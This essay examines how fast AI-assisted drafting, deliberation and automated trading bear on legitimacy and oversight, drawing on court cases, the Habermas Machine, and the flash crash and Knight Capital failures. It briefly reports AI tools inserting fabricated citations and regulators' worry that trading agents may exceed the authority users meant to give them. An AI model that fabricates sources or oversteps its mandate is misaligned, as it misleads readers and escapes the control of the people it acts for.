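Invented citations are easy to check for, yet they have reached official documents. In May 2025 a US commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health with more than 500 references. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that seven of the cited studies did not exist. Looking up every reference would have taken about 17 hours at two minutes each. The White House blamed formatting problems and did not say whether anyone had used AI. In Australia, the consultancy Deloitte refunded part of its fee for an A$440,000 government report on welfare rules. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited works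 that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that its team had used a language model.

In both cases outsiders found the errors after publication. Experts in AI can miss such errors too. Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for healthcare at Columbia University, told Fortune (2026) that a tool he was using to polish a paper had inserted a fabricated source, which he missed but the journal caught.

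### The dispute over the "human in the loop"

Officials often answer worries about AI by promising a "human in the loop", a person who will review what the system does. Dooling, in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, objects that this turns the people who should be making the decisions into checkers. Her example is DOGE's repeal plan, which gave lawyers 30 minutes for each proposed and final rule. A person can read about 7,100 words in that time, less than a fifth of a 40,000-word draft.

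Dooling would object even if the lawyers had a week to review a draft. Judges sometimes find that a ruling they were sure of "won't write", because the gaps in the reasoning appear only when they try to set it down. Someone editing a finished draft can easily accept its framing and miss those gaps. She argues that officials with a legal duty to give reasons must write those reasons themselves, without drafts from AI, contractors or lobbyists. On this view, some of the time AI saves is time in which officials would have discovered that they were wrong.

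Dooling's argument is strongest for contested policy choices. It is weaker for the many pages of a regulation that describe its history or restate the statute, where writing is less likely to change anyone's mind. Aida, who shares most of Dooling's worries, concedes that officials may become so attached to a proposal that they ignore comments even when they write every word themselves. A model that lists the best objections might then lead them to reconsider. One participant in a discussion recorded in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary* suggested that AI sort and condense the comments while people judge their substance. That saves time only if those people can rely on the sorting, so officials need a way to check it without reading every comment.

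Sampling is the cheapest way. After the disability consultation closed, the Consult team had a reviewer check 200 responses to each question, and the scores held up. A sample measures how often a tool makes its common mistakes, but it says little about rare ones. The chance that a sample of 200 contains a point that a share q of the responses make is

1 − (1 − q)^200

A random sample of 200 responses has an 87 per cent chance of including a point that one response in 100 makes, and an 18 per cent chance if one in 1,000 makes it. If a single engineer among 20,000 respondents explains that a safety valve would fail in cold weather, the chance that the sample includes that response is 1 per cent. Sampling may be enough to tell a minister how the public feels, but an agency that has to answer every significant comment could lose in court if it misses the engineer's response.

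AI checkers can read everything, and a program that looks up each citation would have caught the seven missing studies. For questions of interpretation, Najera and colleagues propose running several models and sending people the comments on which the models disagree. This uses scarce reading time well, but nobody reads the comments on which all the models agree, and the models may agree because they all missed the same thing. In the researchers' test, four models and one person separately labelled 40 comments, then labelled them again after seeing other labels. When the person revised a label, the new label was often an idea that none of the models had produced. This is only one person's judgement on a small sample, but it suggests that a fifth model would not replace the human reader.

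Summaries reduce how much officials have to read. France's tax authority presented an early example, LLaMandement, in early 2024. Its staff had to summarise the thousands of amendments that members of parliament propose to each budget, so that ministers would have a briefing note on every one during the debate. They trained an open model from Meta on summaries that officials had written, and reported that it worked about as well as a specialist drafter. Amendments suit this treatment because most are short, and an official who doubts a summary can read the original in a minute. A 400-word summary of a 40,000-word draft cuts the reading by 99 per cent, but the reader can't tell from it what was left out. A fixed structure helps a little, because if every summary must include who pays, which laws change and the main objection, a blank line shows that something is missing.

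A government could also limit its AI's output to what staff can evaluate, as Ascher suggests. Even a strict limit would allow fast work. On the assumptions above, reading a draft and checking its 100 sources takes about 19.5 hours, so ten reviewers could finish about 15 drafts a week. But the radiologists looked at only one image at a time and still accepted the wrong suggestions, so a manageable workload does not remove automation bias.

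A government also cannot limit what the public sends in. Skerry opposes any rule that would stop people using AI to edit their own comments, and wants better technology for identifying fraudulent comments. Without it, staff have to ask people whether they wrote their messages, and when staff in Southern California did this, only five people replied.

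## Two rushed laws in court and the argument for slow deliberation

Reviewers may need time after reading a draft to decide what they think of it, and people who would oppose it may need time to learn that it exists. Several political theorists argue that allowing this time is part of what makes a law legitimate, meaning that people have reason to accept it as binding even when they disagree with it. Legislators in Israel and Germany have gone to court with a similar complaint, that laws were rushed. AI played no part in those laws, but legislators would have cause to complain far more often if a ministry could redraft a bill in an afternoon.

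### The Israeli tax on third apartments

In December 2016 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed a tax on people who owned three or more apartments. The tax was one chapter in a package of several hundred pages that accompanied the budget. The Knesset's Finance Committee debated the final wording on 15 December in a session that lasted about eight hours and ran into the night. Members first saw the new draft when the debate on it began. Some asked for another session the next day, but the chair did not call one, and opposition members walked out. The Knesset's legal adviser then warned in a letter that the process had a fundamental defect. The Speaker asked the chair to consider reconvening the committee, but the chair did not do so.

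In *Quintinsky v. Knesset* (2017), Israel's High Court of Justice voided the tax by four votes to one, although the Knesset had broken none of its formal rules. Bar-Siman-Tov knew of no earlier case in any country in which judges had struck down a law solely because legislators had too little chance to take a real part in making it (*In Wake of Controversial Enactment Process of Trump’s Tax Bill*, 2017).

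The test came from a 2004 case brought by poultry farmers. Judges could intervene only if a defect went "to the heart of the process", for example because members had no practical possibility of knowing what they were voting on, or of forming a position on it. For 13 years the court rejected every challenge under this test. Justice Noam Sohlberg, who wrote the majority opinion in 2017, emphasized the ability to form a position. A member has to be able to work through the information independently and decide for or against the bill, even if only in a very basic way.

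Sohlberg suggested that judges could compare the length of the debate with the length and complexity of the bill, and ask whether the bill was debated separately and whether the debate changed the text. They could also check what factual material came with the bill and how long members had it beforehand. None of these factors settles the matter alone, and members who choose not to use their opportunity have no claim.

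The majority accepted that members probably knew what they were voting on, because officials had explained the bill. An AI assistant that compared the two drafts and explained every change would have added little. Members lacked the chance to raise objections with colleagues and hear the answers while they were awake enough to weigh them. The court sent the tax back only to the committee stage, so the Knesset could have fixed the defect by holding a proper committee debate and the votes that follow it.

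Justice Meni Mazuz, who dissented, thought Knesset members had had plenty of time. The government published its proposal on 2 August 2016 and invited comments, and the bill reached the Knesset on 31 October. The Finance Committee first debated it for two and a half hours on 21 November. In the three weeks before the night session, finance officials met members from both sides, the committee's legal advisers, and the professional bodies of lawyers and accountants. Most of the late changes were ones members had asked for. Mazuz did not think the process was one to be proud of, but he could not accept that members had had no practical possibility of forming a view in nearly five months. He also objected that judges who assess the length and influence of a debate are grading parliament's work, which he said courts in the United States, England, Canada and Germany do not do.

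The majority counted the time from when members saw the final wording, and Mazuz counted it from when the government published the idea. AI would probably widen the gap between those two dates. If a ministry can answer each request with a complete new draft overnight, a bill may be public for five months even though nobody outside the ministry has had the current version for more than a day. Only the majority's way of counting would reveal that problem.

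### The German heating law, 2023 to 2026

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took up a similar complaint in 2023. On 19 April the federal cabinet approved a bill to move home heating away from oil and gas. The finance minister said on record that the governing parties would still change it a good deal, and they argued over the changes until late June. On Friday 30 June the economics ministry sent the responsible committee of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, a 94-page comparison of the old and proposed texts and 14 pages of explanation. Experts commented the following Monday, the formal amendments arrived on Tuesday afternoon, and the final vote was due on Friday 7 July. Members would have had the revised text for seven of the 79 days between cabinet approval and the final vote.

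Thomas Heilmann, an opposition Christian Democrat, asked the Federal Constitutional Court to stop the vote until members had had the essential text for 14 days. On 5 July, the judges voted five to two to stop it for that week. They explained in *Preliminary injunction as to legislative proceedings* (2023) that members have a right to deliberate as well as to vote, and that they must be able to process information as well as receive it. A member could read 108 pages over a weekend but would have difficulty working out what they meant.

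The judges compared the harm that each possible mistake would do, without deciding whether the timetable had violated Heilmann's rights. If they wrongly stopped the vote, the law could still take effect on 1 January 2024 as planned, but a member who had wrongly lost the chance to deliberate could never get it back. They chose not to impose the 14 days because they wanted to interfere as little as possible with parliament's control of its own schedule.

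The Bundestag passed the law on 8 September 2023 in the wording that its committee had settled in July. The extra nine weeks did very little harm, because the law still took effect on the original date.

Some constitutional lawyers disliked the order. *Macht das Bundesverfassungsgericht nun Heizungspolitik?* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) argued that the constitution offers no basis for minimum periods and that judges are badly placed to set them. The court turned down every later request.

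| Decision | What the applicants wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | Stop the final vote on the heating law | Granted for that week, 5 to 2 |
| 13 March 2025 | Stop the outgoing Bundestag from amending the constitution | Refused |
| 20 March 2025 | Stop the state governments' chamber from approving the amendment | Refused |
| July 2026 | Stop the final vote on a new heating law | Refused |
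| 23 July 2026 | Declare that the 2023 timetable had violated members' rights | Rejected unanimously |

The March 2025 cases arose after a federal election, when the outgoing Bundestag held special sittings to loosen the constitution's limits on government borrowing before the new one met. A member who belonged to no party group applied for an injunction on 10 March, complaining that she did not yet have the papers for the first reading. Her staff contracts were ending, and without a party group she had no shared staff to turn to. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Erfolglose Eilanträge einer fraktionslosen Abgeordneten des 20. Deutschen Bundestags* (2025) explains that the new Bundestag had to convene within 30 days of the election, so an injunction would probably have ended the amendment altogether. Members who wanted to vote for it would then have lost their own rights for good.

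The same day, the judges also dismissed another group's complaint about the lack of time because the applicants had not substantiated it (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2025). The Bundestag passed the amendment on 18 March. Two days later the judges refused to stop the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments, from approving it (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Erneuter erfolgloser Eilantrag im Organstreitverfahren bzgl Grundgesetzänderungen*, 2025). By this reasoning, a member is most likely to win an injunction when the timetable has room for delay, and least likely when a majority is hurrying to meet a real deadline.

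The judges heard Heilmann's main case in February 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundesverfassungsgericht* (2026), and ruled against him on 23 July, three years after the injunction. Rath's *Zack-Zack-Gesetzgebung ist erlaubt* (2026) reports that the court found no minimum deliberation time for bills or for fundamental amendments, and rejected the claim as inadmissible. Melcher and Krefting's *Heizungsgesetz-Urteil* (2026) adds that the judges were unanimous and set no concrete limits. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Ein Tempolimit für Gesetzgebung?* (2026) instead reports a finding that the timetable had not violated parliament's rights. The two accounts may be compatible, since German judges treat a claim as inadmissible if the applicant has not shown that a violation was possible. In a comment for taz, Rath complained that a government may now hand in a 200-page amendment shortly before the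 vote, which he thinks turns lawmaking into a farce.

By then the Bundestag had passed another heating law, and opponents had again gone to court. The new government had scheduled the final readings for the last week before the 2026 summer break, as the old one had in 2023. The left-wing party Die Linke and some of its members argued that this was too short notice and that the government had withheld information, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). The court rejected their urgent application that week, according to *Building Modernization Act*, a press release from the gas industry association Die Gas- und Wasserstoffwirtschaft, which welcomed the decision. The Bundestag passed the law on 10 July.

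Parliament had the new bill for 58 days after the cabinet approved it on 13 May, but changed very little. The governing parties had done the important bargaining before there was a bill, agreeing on the main points on 24 February and on protection for tenants on 30 April. According to BMWE's *Gebäudemodernisierungsgesetz beschlossen* (2026), a summary from the economics ministry, the provisions implementing both agreements went through parliament unchanged. More time for debate would have helped the opposition explain its objections to voters, but it probably would not have altered the law.

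### Time as part of what makes a law legitimate

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is an unlikely source of support for Heilmann, because he has argued for much of his career that judges should not overturn the laws of elected legislatures. But he also expects a lot of legislatures. His essay *Principles of Legislation* (2006) sets out what legislators owe to the people who will live under their laws. They should take care, because a law changes many lives at once. They should respect disagreement by treating opponents as people who have reasoned about the question and reached another answer. And they should deliberate responsively, listening to one another with some willingness to be persuaded.

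Waldron's argument explains why someone on the losing side might still accept a law. A tenant who thinks a heating law is a mistake can see that representatives who shared that view had an equal chance to speak and vote, and that the majority had to hear them. This requires time for opponents to prepare a case and for the majority to consider it. No specific number of days follows from his principles, which may be one reason judges have found it hard to set one.

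In *What Time Is It?* (1997), the political theorist Sheldon Wolin argued that democratic politics needs "an element of leisure", by which he meant an unhurried pace. Deliberation takes time because people bring conflicting but legitimate claims that can't be ranked by a simple measure. Wolin thought the economy and popular culture had come to move at the speed of innovation, while politics remained slower. A firm can drop a product that fails after six months, but a political community has to keep living with the people who lost the vote.

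William Scheuerman, another political theorist, is more concerned with who gains from speed. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), he describes how liberal constitutions had legislatures make general rules for the future, courts judge past events, and executives act in the present. When economic and social life speeds up, general rules go out of date sooner, and the executive gains power over the other branches because it can act at once. The EU's urgent procedure, with its limited room for amendments, seems to fit this pattern.

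The sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues in *Social Acceleration* (published in English in 2013) that democracies take longer to form a shared will as societies become more diverse and their problems more complicated, while rapid changes in technology and markets leave less time to do it. Decisions then move to executives, courts and companies, which do not have to wait for the public to decide.

Rosa and Scheuerman wrote these books before language models, and Rosa in particular assumes that people cannot speed up the process of reaching an understanding as they have sped up transport. If AI can do some of that work, the same diagnosis becomes an argument for using it. A parliament that could examine a bill properly in two weeks would have less reason to hand the question to a minister who decides in two days.

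### The case against slowness

In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), the American law professor Nicholas Bagley attacks the belief that more procedure makes government more legitimate. He mainly criticizes lawyers who want federal agencies to do more good yet defend the rules that slow them down. These lawyers usually argue that procedure gives agencies legitimacy and protects them from capture, meaning control by the industries they regulate.

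Bagley thinks both reasons are weak. People judge a government mainly by whether it seems "capable, informed, prompt, responsive, and fair", so an agency that follows every step but spends seven years on a food safety rule may lose public trust. Industries can also afford the lawyers and consultants who are best at using procedures. Everyone can use a longer comment period, but a trade association with a staff of 50 will use it more effectively than the industry's customers will.

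Delay also favours the status quo. While an agency spends four years on a rule about factory smoke, the factory's neighbours keep breathing the smoke, though nobody asked for their consent. An agency has to go through few procedures to justify doing nothing. Bagley's critics can point out that procedure slows repeals too, and many people who share his aims were glad of this when the Trump administration set out to repeal regulations. Bagley answers that people who want government to do less still gain more from a system that makes every action hard, because they want inaction.

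Bagley wants people who defend a particular procedural step to show that it is worth the time it takes, though he does not want to abolish procedure. By that standard, the German injunction at first seems not to have been worth the delay, since the Bundestag passed the same text nine weeks later. Waldron's side could answer that the delay was valuable because it gave members an opportunity to deliberate, and that nobody could have known beforehand that they would not use it. Both sides might agree that the delay was acceptable because the law still took effect on time.

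The theorists disagree partly about the factual question of whether people accept a law less readily when it is passed quickly. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler reported on interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and courts. Their willingness to accept authority depended heavily on whether they thought the procedure had been fair, and having a chance to state their case was an important part of that fairness. Tyler studied individual encounters with officials, so his findings may not carry over to legislation. But they suggest that people care about being heard, and a long process is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

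### Whether AI could supply access, understanding and reply faster

On a third view, time matters only because people have needed it to gain access to a decision, understand it and get a reply. If a system could provide these in days, the remaining months would have no value. The best-known experiment on this used the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that laws are legitimate if everyone affected could agree to them in a free and reasoned discussion.

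Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. More than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom took part in their experiments, in small groups that discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person first wrote an opinion privately. A language model then wrote several candidate statements of the group's common view, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings to run a simulated election and showed the group the statements that did best. Members criticised the winning statement in writing, the system produced revised versions, and the group voted on those.

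Participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges also rated the machine's statements higher for clarity and fairness. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process, while groups whose members only exchanged opinions did not move closer together. The revised statements took account of criticism from the minority, although support for the majority position also grew. A further trial with a representative sample of the British population gave similar results.

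A preference of 56 to 44 is real but modest, and the human mediators were other participants with an incentive to write well, not professionals. The system also could not check facts or keep a discussion on the subject. Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, told the Guardian that the group's statement could most affect a minority too small to influence it. She added that participants had no chance to explain their feelings to one another, which is how people in mediation often come to sympathise with the other side.

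The last point is serious under Habermas's theory, in which agreement carries weight when people give each other reasons and answer them. In the experiment nobody answered anyone, because each person wrote to the machine and read what it wrote back. The groups were also agreeing only on a paragraph, with nothing at stake if they gave way. A heating law makes some people pay thousands of euros, and a well-written statement of common ground does not remove that cost.

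Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, works on a similar idea with larger groups, which Tang calls "broad listening" as a counterpart to broadcasting. It is meant to let an institution hear millions of people, and let them hear one another. An early tool was Polis, a website where people agree or disagree with short statements and can add their own, but can't reply to anyone else's. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights the statements that win support across the groups. Since nobody gains from attacking an opponent, people have a reason to look for wording that the other side will accept. Language models can now do something comparable with longer contributions.

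According to Tang, in March 2024 the Taiwanese government texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers to ask for help with fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used fake videos of celebrities. It selected 447 volunteers for online discussions in groups of about ten. AI tools transcribed and summarised the discussions, and the groups largely agreed that platforms should verify advertisers and share the liability for fraud. Parliament passed a law along these lines that July. Taiwan's officials knew whom they were hearing from, unlike the Southern California officials who received 20,000 emails without knowing who had sent them.

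Four months is quick for a law with new duties for large companies, although few voters defended the advertisements. The tools mainly saved the weeks that officials would have needed to organise and digest the discussions. They would save less time where the public is divided about what it wants, as it was over the apartment tax and the heating law, because a tool for finding common ground can only identify agreement that already exists.

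### A year of argument in an hour

Suppose each of the Bundestag's 630 members has an AI delegate that knows the member's views, record and constituency. The government publishes a heating bill at 9 a.m. By 10 a.m. the delegates have exchanged every argument that members, lobbyists and experts would otherwise have made over the next year, and worked out the cost of several hundred amendments. Each member receives an accurate report of the distinct arguments, the best reply to each, and the points the member's own side could not answer. The members still vote on the bill themselves.

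Much of a parliamentary year would be unnecessary. Debates repeat themselves, and a year of argument about a heating law might contain 50 distinct points, which a member could study in two or three days. The report would also spread access more evenly than parliaments do now. The independent member who went to court in March 2025 had no staff, and an AI delegate as good as any minister's would have answered most of that complaint. Bagley could welcome all of this, and Waldron a good part of it.

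But the members would still have to be persuaded. A delegate's concession doesn't change its member's mind, and the member may disagree with it after reading the report. Sohlberg's test is whether members could form a position themselves, so a vote at eleven o'clock would fail it. A vote a week later, after members had read the reports and argued about the hardest points in person, would probably pass. Members could also authorize the delegates to vote, but then the losing side's reason to obey would be that one program had persuaded another, which is much weaker than the reason Waldron offers.

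Rushed laws also leave out people outside parliament. A landlord or a heating engineer may learn that a bill affects them only when someone they know mentions it. AI agents that read every bill and alerted people the same evening could shorten this step a great deal, provided they were not available only to people who can pay. But people then have to talk to colleagues, find out whether others share their worry, join or start a group, and get an appointment with their representative. Most of them have jobs, so this takes weeks however quickly they hear about the bill.

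Some arguments depend on events that would not have happened by ten o'clock. Over a year, there may be a cold winter, a jump in the gas price, or a town that tries the new rules and finds too few installers. The delegates could forecast such events, perhaps better than people can, but they could not report them. Governments rarely wait on purpose for this kind of evidence, so the need for it supports pilot schemes more than slow debate.

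Evidence that support for a law lasts is harder to replace. A majority that still wants a law after six months has shown that its support lasts, which no amount of argument in an hour can establish. This matters especially when the bill follows a scandal or a disaster. Bagley would object that delay also tests which side has the resources to keep going, and that it is an inefficient way to find out what people want.

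A legislature could keep part of this test and still act quickly by passing a law that expires after two years unless members renew it. The waiting would then come after the decision. This would work reasonably well for an apartment tax, which the government can refund, but badly for heating, because a household that replaces its boiler under a temporary law is left with the new system for 20 years.

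Debate on an ordinary bill seems to need several weeks that cannot be shortened, rather than a year, though that is a guess and a divided public might need longer. Heilmann's 14 days would have been enough for members of parliament but perhaps not for the public. Since the German judges have declined to set a minimum, a parliament that wants to keep those weeks will have to write them into its own rules and make them hard for a hurried majority to waive.

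## Automated trading, where firms already decide in fractions of a second

Financial firms stopped approving individual trades long ago. A program follows prices, decides what to buy or sell and commits the firm's money, and the people responsible find out afterwards. One such firm, Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about ten per cent of all trading in shares listed in the United States in 2011 and 2012. Two failures of trading programs, one of them at Knight, led to unusually detailed official accounts of what can go wrong.

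### How a firm hands over the decision

People at the firm make the slow decisions. They choose a strategy, write or buy the software, and limit how much capital it can use and how large its orders can be. The software trades within those limits. Knight's order router took a customer's order, checked what was available on different exchanges and sent out smaller "child" orders to fill it. An exchange's computer matched each child order with somebody willing to take the other side. Knight owned whatever the router bought by mistake and answered to customers and regulators for the result.

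Once a firm has chosen its strategy, a trade involves almost no bargaining time, because the exchange matches a buyer and a seller who have already named their prices. No law requires a notice period either. Nearly all of a trade's decision cycle is therefore work time, which machines can shorten almost without limit.

The limits a firm sets on a trading program are the program's mandate, and the firm can make them tight or loose. Someone with a large order can ask an intermediary to find buyers, enter orders by hand, or use a program that takes price, time or volume into account.

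### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down 4 per cent, fell another 5 or 6 per cent in minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints the summary of their report.

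At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It set a program to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this kind, the group had combined manual orders with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

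The instruction created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within moments, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth among themselves. Volume rose, so the selling program sold faster. Selling 75,000 contracts at 9 per cent of volume requires about 833,000 contracts to change hands. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) calculate in *The Flash Crash* that volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. At the earlier pace, the same instruction would have taken roughly two and a half hours.

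By 2:45 p.m., offers to buy the contract had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning, and its price fell 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

The selling program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards, while prices were rising. Heavy selling alone therefore cannot explain the crash, which also depended on buyers disappearing. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records identifying the account behind every trade in the contract over four days, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last available offers ahead of slower traders. They could not estimate what this cost the others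 because the CFTC had cut off academics' access to the data.

The sudden fall then set off built-in safety pauses in many firms' trading programs at once, which disrupted trading in individual shares. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold. Each pause made sense for the firm that used it, but together they took so many buyers and sellers out of the market that some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

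Most shares were back at sensible prices by 3 p.m. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from what the shares had traded at around 2:40.

In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit". The official report did not name the mutual fund group. Many people blamed Waddell & Reed, which said it had not disrupted the market intentionally. The authorities punished Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader, for spoofing, which means misleading others by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program's fake orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the contract that day. He cancelled them at 2:40, about five minutes before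 the price reached its low.

A court ordered Sarao to pay more than $38 million and banned him from trading. He served four months in a London jail after his arrest in 2015, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). Because Sarao had deceived other traders, his case offers little guidance on who should pay when an honest firm's program does damage.

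### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight's failure was simpler. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it to a technician who did not copy new code to one of eight servers. Knight was updating its router to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders that was about to open, and no second person checked the technician's work.

The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a running count of shares to determine when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that count elsewhere in the software and did not test Power Peg again. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

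On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and set off the old function. Without a working count, the function kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' orders. In 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owed $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on them, or about $10 million a minute.

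Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. From about 8 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the router. If the position grew steadily, it passed $2 million in about a second.

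The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when volume was high. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

Human review failed here even though attentive people were present. Somebody could have disconnected the router, but nobody understood quickly enough what it was doing. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way.

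Most of the cost of Knight's mistake was the trading loss, which brought the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The fine was about a fortieth of the loss. The SEC penalised the firm but no individual. It criticised the chief executive's annual certificate for stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rules, rather than that its controls did comply, but accepted that this was a drafting error.

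### Limits that people set in advance

Knight broke the SEC's market access rule, then fairly new, which the agency had adopted in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders beyond a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's case was the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

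On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the flash crash, the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares. Any share in the S&P 500 that moved 10 per cent within five minutes would stop trading for five minutes. Regulators also studied price bands, which block trades outside a set range but let others continue, and the exchanges introduced them in 2013. CME Group (2010) had asked for uniform price limits and brief pauses like its own across the markets.

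People made all of these decisions, and they argued for weeks about whether 10 per cent was the right threshold and five minutes the right length. A computer then applies the answer in a fraction of a second, as often as necessary, without further argument. Other institutions could copy this arrangement, since it keeps the slow bargaining and reuses the result.

A five-minute trading pause gives a person time to check the news and call a colleague. The CME's pause lasted five seconds, barely long enough to read a screen, so it probably helped mainly by letting programs reset and new orders arrive. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses with a fixed reopening procedure so that buyers return together, which would avoid the problem of each firm withdrawing separately.

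Preset limits protect only against what their designers thought of. Market-wide circuit breakers existed in 2010, but the fall was not deep enough to trigger them. Knight had a price cap, set 9.5 per cent away from the best quote, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 did.

### AI agents that trade

The programs in both cases followed fixed instructions. An AI agent can work out its own strategy, which makes its actions harder for its owner to predict or explain. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) covers the risks of such agents. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a FINRA executive, lists several, including that an agent may exceed the authority its user meant to give it and that its reasoning may be too complicated to audit. He writes that firms are beginning to explore several types of agents, including ones that execute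 trades, and that existing rules still apply to them.

Regulators in Britain and the United States mostly want firms to remain responsible for what their machines do. SEC chairman Paul Atkins does not think AI needs an entirely new regime. Atkins (2026) said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy, though errors could spread at "an alarming speed" if many firms used the same ones. Rathi (2026), the head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, agreed in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that accountability must stay clear, but said that legislation "will never keep up". His agency is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" for monitoring wholesale markets.

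Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England is less sure that existing rules are enough. In *Agents of change* (2026), she said that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. She worries that agents responding alike to the same event could deepen a fall in prices, and raised the possibility of kill switches that stop trading across a whole market. She also thinks it is unrealistic to have a person in the loop for every action. The Bank is running simulations with other central banks to learn which features of agents cause them to move together. High-frequency programs caused a similar problem in 2010, so even reliable agents could pose this risk.

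Ordinary investors can already use such agents. According to Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, the brokerage Robinhood opened customers' accounts to them less than a month before 23 June 2026. On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democratic members of Congress sent Atkins 13 questions. They pointed out that brokers let customers connect other companies' agents but say they do not control, supervise or audit those agents. They asked what liability the developers bear and whether a broker keeps all its usual duties to the customer, and requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), reported finding no public reply as of 13 August.

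Knight owned the software, the capital and the broker's licence, so it was clear who would pay. When a customer's agent trades, the money belongs to the customer, the model to a developer and the licence to the broker, so "the firm that deploys the tool" could mean either the developer or the broker. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) argues that Robinhood's contract terms do not settle who counts as the adviser, and that the SEC may have to decide case by case in disputes that could last years.

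### Which other decisions could work this way

Machine-speed trading works tolerably well because of features that most large public and corporate decisions lack.

| | A share trade | A merger | A budget | A statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an agreed measure of success? | Yes, money, often the same day | Partly, after some years | Rarely | Rarely |
| Is each decision small and standard? | Yes | No | Some payments are | No |
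| Can someone correct it quickly? | Usually, at a cost | No | In part | Seldom |
| Does whoever decides bear the loss? | Mostly | Partly | No | No |

An agreed measure is useful only if it is the right one. The selling program in 2010 met its target of 9 per cent of volume, but it was the wrong target. Agreeing on a measure is harder for a government budget, because ministers who disagree about hospitals and roads are disagreeing about what to measure.

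Small decisions let a firm learn cheaply and cap its losses. Knight's router traded about 100 shares at a time, so a working limit could have stopped it almost immediately. Mars paid $35.9 billion for Kellanova in one decision, and it would have learned little about how well the companies would combine by buying 1 per cent of the shares first.

Both trading failures were corrected quickly, though Knight lost about 7 per cent of the value of the positions it had to unwind. A company cannot reverse a merger that quickly once it has closed offices and dismissed staff. A government can amend a budget or repeal a statute, but by then people will have spent the money or rearranged their lives around the law.

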